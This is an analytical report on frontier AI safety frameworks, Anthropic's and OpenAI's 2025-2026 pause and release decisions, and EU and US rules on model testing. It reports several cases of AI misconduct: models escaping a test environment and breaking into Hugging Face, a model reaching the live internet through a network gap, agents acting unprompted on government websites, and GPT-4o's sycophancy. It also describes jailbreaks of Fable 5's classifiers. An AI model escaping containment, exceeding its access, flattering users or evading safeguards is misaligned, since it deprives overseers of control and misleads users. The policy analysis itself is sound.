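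OpenAI sets more specific conditions for lowering its safeguards in response to a rival. It must confirm that the rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. These limits are useful, but they still tie one company's standard to another's. If several companies each promise only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, all of them can end up with weaker safeguards than any would have chosen alone.

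A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the trained model work, cannot later withdraw the model or control how people use it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, after a critical report on company safety, Mistral, a French developer of such open-weight models, said its customers could build in the safety controls they needed. That is a reasonable answer for a hospital or a bank, but someone who wants to use the model to make a weapon has no reason to add controls.

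### Scoring the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed assessment of these policies. It scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The criteria included whether a company states the most risk it will accept, whether it has an executive responsible for risk, and whether internal auditors check its decisions. The researchers, from SaferAI, gave quotations, reasoning and suggested improvements for each of the 780 scores.

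Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if, for every criterion, it adopted the best practice found at any of the 12 companies.

| Area | Median score (%) | Score with the best existing practices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16 | 47 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17 | 39 |
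| Treating risks (safeguards) | 21 | 54 |
| Governance | 20 | 75 |
| Overall | 18 | 54 |

The absolute scores are low partly because of the standard used. Nuclear power and aviation have had decades to learn from accidents, while AI companies have had these policies for about two years. The last column is a fairer comparison because it includes only commitments that some AI company has already made. The gap is widest in governance, where companies also have the weakest excuse, since they can appoint a risk officer without any advance in the science of testing. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

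The researchers scored companies' written policies rather than their behavior, so a careless company that copied the best parts of its rivals' policies could outscore a careful company with a vague one. But vague wording is still a fault if a policy is meant to let outsiders predict what a company will do. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps such as pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

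Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They argued that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless the company records and explains its changes.

Anthropic does keep such a record, but some of its policy changes are still hard to judge. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The February version covered models that could significantly help expert teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The revised version covers damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but only if the model can stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. The new threshold requires less potential harm but more ability, so a model could reach it sooner or later than the old one.

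### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force until February 2026, was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic had promised from the start to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

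On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with two lists. One sets out what it plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions. The other recommends what the whole industry should do to keep the risk low, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following that list unilaterally. It will publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them, but the goals are not "hard commitments".

Anthropic's main argument was that overall risk depends on every developer. If it stopped while less careful companies carried on, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

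Anthropic gave three further reasons: ambiguous tests made it hard to convince others of the danger, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. On the last point, it cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

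The last reason is strong. If a company promises to pause until it has safeguards it cannot achieve, it has promised to stop indefinitely, and it would be under great pressure to redefine the safeguards so that it could claim to have met them. Anthropic said it had considered making the higher levels easy to meet and rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. The argument about competitors is less certain. Anthropic feared having to stop while others went ahead without strong safeguards, but acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It also credited the old policy with pushing it to develop better safeguards, which it had introduced in May 2025 at reasonable cost. That success is a reason to keep a binding requirement, at least for the levels a company can reach alone.

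Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations under its new policy. In both, it has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

- Anthropic is clearly ahead and no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as long as it needs to show that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead.
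- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that their risk is contained. It will then delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

The more likely case lies between these, with several companies close together and at least one of them careless. Anthropic does not promise to pause in that case. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause, and in the July version it says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Employees and critics can cite this, but the choice remains with the company.

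### Did Anthropic break its word?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and helped METR develop the idea of these policies, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

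The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded it had broken its commitments. Some thought that no laboratory's safety promises were now worth anything. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the non-profit Center for AI Safety warned of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, giving companies a reason to loosen them further.

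Karnofsky is right that Anthropic changed its policy by a route the policy allowed. But his defence confirms the critics' more important point. If a company can withdraw a promise to pause before it has had to stop because of it, outsiders can't rely on that promise when stopping would be expensive.

The dispute sharpened on 18 November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories include safety researchers, the psychologist Steven Pinker and people who want AI developed as fast as possible. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers gave the loss of the pause commitments as an example.

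The pledges did become weaker, but Anthropic announced the February change in a long post explaining what it was giving up, so it is unfair to say this was done quietly. That description better fits a revision in May 2025, when Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that its new security standard, introduced that month, had to withstand. Anthropic still recorded the change and gave the reason that few employees could steal a model and that attackers were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a released one.

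Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was holding back its next model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the delay would give researchers time to develop new protections and that Amodei might extend it in January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) described it as a delay in training, but Johnson and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, both described it as a delay in release.

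The timing alone doesn't show that Amodei was answering his critics. His accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them. It argues that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. This is consistent with Anthropic's position in February that pauses work best when they bind everyone.

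The delay is also some evidence of what a pause costs. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss, though they might react differently to the open-ended pause that the old policy could have required.

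## Have dangerous-capability results changed what companies release?

Dangerous-capability tests have led companies to add safeguards, restrict who can use a model and delay general release by a few months. No company in the cases here abandoned a model because of a test. Written rules explain the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI added in 2025 better than the events of 2026. Anthropic's policy did not require its best-known delay, that of Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI paused training in August and September 2026 mainly because models had got past its controls.

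### Safeguards added because tests could not rule out danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections than it had used on any earlier model. Its policy at the time required them unless tests showed that a model was safely below the threshold for helping people make biological and similar weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, though it had not established that it had. In one of the company's trials, people who used Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic added software that checks conversations for help with such weapons and blocks it, and tightened security around the model's weights.

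Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day. People who used it in the same trial scored about 1.7 times as high as the internet group. Anthropic judged that it could still rule out Sonnet 4 having reached the threshold, and released the model under its older, lighter protections. Since the company, the policy and the date were the same for both models, the test results are the most likely reason for the different treatment. None of the face recognition cases allows a comparison with so few other differences.

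In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It applied the safeguards that its framework requires at the "High" level for biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring conversations automatically and suspending accounts. OpenAI later took the same approach to hacking. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that by December the company was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk.

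The tests changed the conditions of release but apparently not the dates, since neither company said it had postponed these launches because of the results. The burden fell mainly on users whose harmless questions the filters blocked.

### Did the companies act too early?

The best evidence on whether models of that period helped novices came out in February 2026. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

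This result is evidence against the fear that mid-2025 models could turn a novice into a competent virologist, but it can't exclude a smaller effect. The percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other. If the models had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have missed it more often than not. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made people worse, to 2.62.

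Anthropic's own trial had measured how well people wrote plans, which is a different skill from carrying them out. Someone may write a much better plan with a model's help and still contaminate the cell cultures. Both results can therefore be right, and together they suggest that the models helped more with knowledge than with laboratory work.

In hindsight, the safeguards may have prevented little harm by novices. But the companies had to decide seven to nine months before the trial's results came out, and under their rules they were to act when unsure. If ten models in a row give ambiguous results and only one is dangerous, a company that adds safeguards every time will do so needlessly nine times. That can still be a good policy if the safeguards have few drawbacks and the one dangerous model could lead to thousands of deaths. Operators of face recognition systems make a similar choice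 when they set a match threshold.

The argument gets weaker as safeguards restrict researchers more. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passes most requests about biology and chemistry to a less capable model, so researchers lose much of what they pay for. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are and that rivals use this to sell their own models. Anthropic tightened the safeguards because its newer models were better at biology. In one test, these models outperformed software designed for work on proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a simple virus used in gene therapy. A trial of mid-2025 models is poor evidence about the newer models, though it could still have justified looser filters on the older ones.

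### The delay that Anthropic's policy did not require

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance and often worked out how to exploit them. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. This evidence is stronger than a benchmark score because outsiders could check it. Anthropic reported the OpenBSD flaw and others to the software's maintainers, who fixed them.

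Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. They could use it only to find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before attackers got similar tools.

Anthropic stated in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview that its decision not to release the model generally "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The assessment under that policy covered four areas: known biological and chemical weapons, new ones, models that act against their developers' wishes, and AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low in all four. For new biological and chemical weapons, it thought the risk would stay low even with a general release, though with substantial uncertainty. It was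 less confident than for any earlier model that Mythos Preview fell below its threshold for automated research. Hacking was not among the four areas, so Anthropic could have released the model to everyone without breaking its policy.

The test finding therefore influenced the decision through managers' judgement. This worked well in one respect, because the managers responded to a danger that the policy's main assessments did not cover. But they could have reversed the decision the following week without breaking a promise, and a company under more financial pressure might have released the model despite the same results.

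Anthropic also had a commercial reason to wait. It had said that the model was very expensive to run and that it was working on efficiency before any general release. Once partners used up their free credits, they would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. When a model of similar ability reached the public in June, the prices were $10 and $50. A small release in April may therefore have suited a company short of computing power. It was also good publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is powerful. These motives don't make the safety reason false. Anthropic spent up to $100 million in usage credits on the defensive programme, which is hard to explain if cost was the only problem.

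### How similar models reached the public

In April, Anthropic said it eventually aimed to let its customers use models of this class safely, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous output. It released Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that Anthropic had at first considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release.

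The new model was just as good at hacking. In recent tests, a Mythos model had needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But the safeguards had changed. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, examine each request, and if one appears to involve hacking, a weaker model answers instead. Tests of the safeguards persuaded Anthropic to go ahead, after a test of the model's abilities had led it to hold back. Anthropic sold a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, only to trusted partners.

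The length of the delay depends on the starting point. According to Constantin, Amodei counts about four months, from February to June, and says Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. Amodei was answering a critic and had picked nine decisions that showed the company in a good light. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, 15 weeks before Fable 5 came out. But any new model takes some weeks to finish and test, so the extra delay was shorter than that.

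Defenders got a head start of about six months. By October, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That month Anthropic also replaced its list of partners with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

Another test result led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 three days after it went on sale. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told the White House about the findings, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended access for everyone.

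Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the test, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so other researchers could check it. If Anthropic is right, one of the weakest findings in this section led to the most drastic outcome.

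The bypass still led to a lasting change. Anthropic trained a stricter classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. It restored access on 1 July, after 19 days. It then began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The scale would be based on how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on at least the first of these.

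### Moonshot removes attack material from training

A company that publishes a model's weights can't rely on classifiers, because users can run the model without them. The Chinese developer Moonshot instead tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot released the model on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November.

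The reduction was small. The previous model had scored 33%, and the new one gained 48 points with the filtering and would have gained 57.5 without it, so Moonshot's filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the rest, and a developer can't remove that without ruining the product. Someone with the weights could also train the model further on the missing material.

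Moonshot was not among the 12 companies that had published a frontier safety framework by the end of 2025. Its decision shows that a company can act on the danger of hacking without such a framework. But without a stated limit, outsiders could not tell whether 81% was low enough. Moonshot may also have had commercial reasons, since a less dangerous model is easier to sell to cautious businesses abroad.

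### Three delays in one announcement

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 described three separate delays at Anthropic, which some news reports combined into one:

- Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and broadest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend.
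- It paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models.
- It limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces a passage showing that the six weeks apply only to the first delay. Johnson quoted the passage on the other two delays.

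The pause in releases is most closely tied to a test, because Anthropic said it had found its classifiers to be below standard. As with Fable 5, the company was judging the safeguards against the abilities it expected the models to have. The pretraining delay was less closely tied to a test. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models, and that no incident had prompted this. He did not attribute the delay to a model crossing a threshold.

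Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up nearly half of it. According to ABC News, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of work would produce about as much improvement as twelve weeks did the previous year.

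But postponing pretraining doesn't stop other work on existing models. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Nobody can settle that without seeing the original schedule. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause now that Amodei had announced it so publicly, which is a fair point but doesn't replace evidence.

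Anthropic's share price also rose 15.9% that day. Other news may have contributed, but the rise makes it hard to argue that the delay was plainly against the company's commercial interest. A reputation for caution can attract customers and staff, as Amodei argues when he says that responsible companies can push their rivals to match them.

Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Because the wait is fixed, nobody has to decide whether an ambiguous test result is bad enough to trigger it, but Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier.

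### OpenAI's pauses followed incidents

OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 were responses to incidents, meaning things a model had done without permission rather than things it could do. Some of these incidents happened during tests.

In July, OpenAI suspended internal access to a model designed to work on problems for long periods. Limited use had revealed new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company then used those failures to design better tests. Under safety frameworks, testing is supposed to come first and prevent the harm.

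The same month, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking skills had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A high score on the test would have shown much the same ability, but the break-in also showed that OpenAI could not contain the models during testing.

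On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. While it strengthened its safeguards, it also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn from rewards. Many other projects stayed paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

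A capability threshold may have contributed to this decision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) linked the changes to the "Critical" level in OpenAI's framework, which applies even to models in development. OpenAI therefore had a reason to secure its training even without a break-in, but the timing suggests that the break-in made the company stop.

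Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also introduced a new rule. Its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the training or test immediately if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is an if-then commitment, like the promises in safety frameworks, but it is much more specific because it sets a clear trigger, a required action and a deadline. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

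The next pause came a month later, after a model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot on the internet. The model was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause lasted until 1 October, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

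Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the pause became public only hours after OpenAI said it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal government websites. One agent had found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. OpenAI attributes the pause to the network gap, and the review it required fits that explanation. Embarrassment over the government websites may have made a wider pause easier to justify.

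These incidents led to quicker and broader stops than any test score in this section. A company can dispute what a score means, but it is harder to dispute that a model has broken into another company's systems. Incidents also bring in victims, journalists and politicians. But they reveal a danger only after the failure has happened, which will be too late for the worst dangers. Both of OpenAI's training pauses were short and applied to models in development, so they are weak evidence that incidents keep products off the market.

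### Warnings that did not stop a release

The clearest example involves a behavioural fault that no capability threshold covered. In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update did well on standard tests, and a trial with a small share of users suggested they liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, so the testers had no score to support their concern. The company released the update on 25 April.

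Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised bad ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that releasing the update was the wrong decision and that the testers had noticed something important. The company promised to let such concerns block future launches, even when quantitative results look good.

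Commercial interest probably contributed to the mistake, because the user trial measured whether people liked the product, and people like flattery. The withdrawal was easy because OpenAI controlled the product and could restore the previous version. It also had millions of users who could see the fault. The public can't safely discover a model's ability to help with biological weapons this way.

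In other cases, companies released a model despite a warning because their rules allowed it. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, but not the threshold. The company made the model generally available that June and said it would test more often and work faster on safeguards. This is how an early warning is supposed to work, provided that the safeguards are ready before a model reaches the threshold.

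Anthropic also had a warning about Fable 5's safeguards. Before the launch, Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress, in only a brief period of testing, towards a universal jailbreak, a method that would remove the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic disclosed this and released the model. It argued that no developer can prevent every bypass, but that it could make bypasses require substantial resources and catch people who used them. That is a reasonable standard for a product with many layers of protection, but it is hard to measure whether bypasses require enough resources, and Anthropic decided for itself when it had met the standard.

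### The decisions compared

The last column of the table is a judgement about incentives at the time, based on the evidence above. "Mixed" means the company had commercial reasons both for and against what it did. The 2025 precautions and the Mythos Preview decision are mixed because adding safeguards or limiting access let a company sell or show off a powerful model while reducing the chance of a disaster that would have hurt its business.

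| Finding or event | Rule | Action | Duration | Did commercial interest point the same way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025: some testers uneasy | None for this fault | Released, then withdrawn after complaints | Withdrawal began after three days | Yes, for both the release and the withdrawal |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025: biology threshold not ruled out | Anthropic's scaling policy | Stronger safeguards at launch | Lasting | Mixed |
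| ChatGPT agent, July 2025: possible help to novices in biology | OpenAI's framework, applied as a precaution | Stronger safeguards at launch | No end date | Mixed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: exceptional hacking ability | None; managers' judgement | Access for selected defenders only | Nine weeks until a similar model went on sale | Mixed |
| Fable 5, June 2026: bypass found by Amazon | Government order | Suspension, then a stricter classifier | 19 days; classifier remained | No |
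| OpenAI models, summer 2026: break-in at Hugging Face | Framework may have contributed | Training paused, new monitoring | Two weeks, longer for some work | Mostly no |
| OpenAI model, September 2026: reached the live internet | Failed assumption in a safety case | Training, testing and tool use paused | Until 1 October | Mostly no |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026: strong hacking ability | No published threshold known | Attack material removed from training | Permanent in the released weights, unless users retrain them | Mixed |
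| Anthropic's classifiers, November 2026: below standard | Company's own standard | Some launches pushed back | Until the classifiers improve | Mostly no |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026: security and alignment below a new standard | Company's own standard | Pretraining postponed | At least six weeks | Unclear; shares rose |

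## What do governments do with the results of AI model tests?

Governments mostly use the results of dangerous-capability tests to inform themselves and to ask developers for fixes. Neither EU nor US law sets a test score at which a developer must stop. The European Union comes closest, because it can order a dangerous model off the market. California requires developers to explain their results, and New York will from January 2027. Under US federal policy, cooperation is voluntary, although in June 2026 the government used export controls to force two models offline.

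### What a bad result obliges a developer to do

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs in this group. Developers must test these models, reduce any "systemic" risks they find and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, and can require the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

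The EU AI Act does not specify what level of risk is unacceptable. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, partly addresses this. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to send the AI Office a report on the model before release. A bad test result can therefore oblige a signatory to stop, but the signatory writes the criteria and is the first to apply them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

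California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law does not require them to delay a model that does badly in these assessments, but they face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they break their own published framework. The framework is therefore legally binding, although a company can change it if it publishes the change and its reasons.

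The penalties differ greatly in size. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

California also treats tests differently from incidents. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count as such an incident, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The exception is sensible because companies would otherwise have a reason not to look for deception. But it means the state may learn of the clearest warnings only from a brief mention in a published summary.

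In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned the release of any frontier model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The law, called the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

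| | Must the developer stop? | Must it report to the government? | Must it explain in public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | If it signed the code and judges the risk unacceptable, or if the Commission orders it | Yes, before release and after serious incidents | Only in summary, where needed to reduce risk |
| California | Only if its own framework says so | Yes, on internal use and critical incidents | Yes |
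| New York (from January 2027) | Only if its own framework says so | Yes, on safety incidents | Yes |
| US federal policy | No | No; cooperation is voluntary | No |

### A testing centre loses its director and its reports

The US government tests models through a small centre at NIST, the laboratory that publishes the face recognition rankings. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

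The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) cannot block a release, but its tests have led to fixes. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes how the centre expanded its testing agreements with companies in May under his successor, Chris Fall. The Commerce Department then deleted a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without saying why. Fall resigned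 after a few months, and NIST's head has been running the centre since.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which moved the most sensitive testing elsewhere. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with these steps:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities.
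2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence against it, decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen their defences before others get it.

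The order does not say what happens if the government dislikes what it finds in those 30 days. It also states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or "preclearance" of models. A developer whose model scores high is therefore asked, but not required, to cooperate. The benchmark covers only hacking, so the order sets no threshold for biological weapons.

Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who would review models and how much the public would see.

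### The government acts without its own test

Ten days after the administration signed an order promising voluntary cooperation, the Commerce Department banned foreign users from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied even to Anthropic's own foreign-born employees and led the company to suspend Fable 5. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, called it the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

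The finding behind the ban came from Amazon's researchers, not from a government evaluation. Anthropic said the directive did not specify the security concern. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

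CAISI helped to end the ban. Its researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic, which had an interest in reporting a favourable result. Lutnick then wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The process he described closely resembled the preclearance that the executive order did not authorise. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

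OpenAI faced similar pressure at the end of June. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says that OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and that officials approved each partner. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the White House was running "soft compliance". She said companies could in theory decline, but had no real room to refuse once officials decided that a model threatened national security.

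Ji's description fits the events better than the order's text does. Officials have more power over releases than the written policy gives them, and companies can't predict when officials will use it. A developer reading the order in early June could not have foreseen that one outside report on a bypass could take its product off sale within days.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They met the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

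On 4 August officials went through the framework with more than a dozen AI companies. They told the companies that it would not cover open-weight models for now, 高 reports. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption leaves out the models for which a check before release matters most, since their developers can't withdraw them later. But delaying release for a check would put American open models at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, whose developers would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review.

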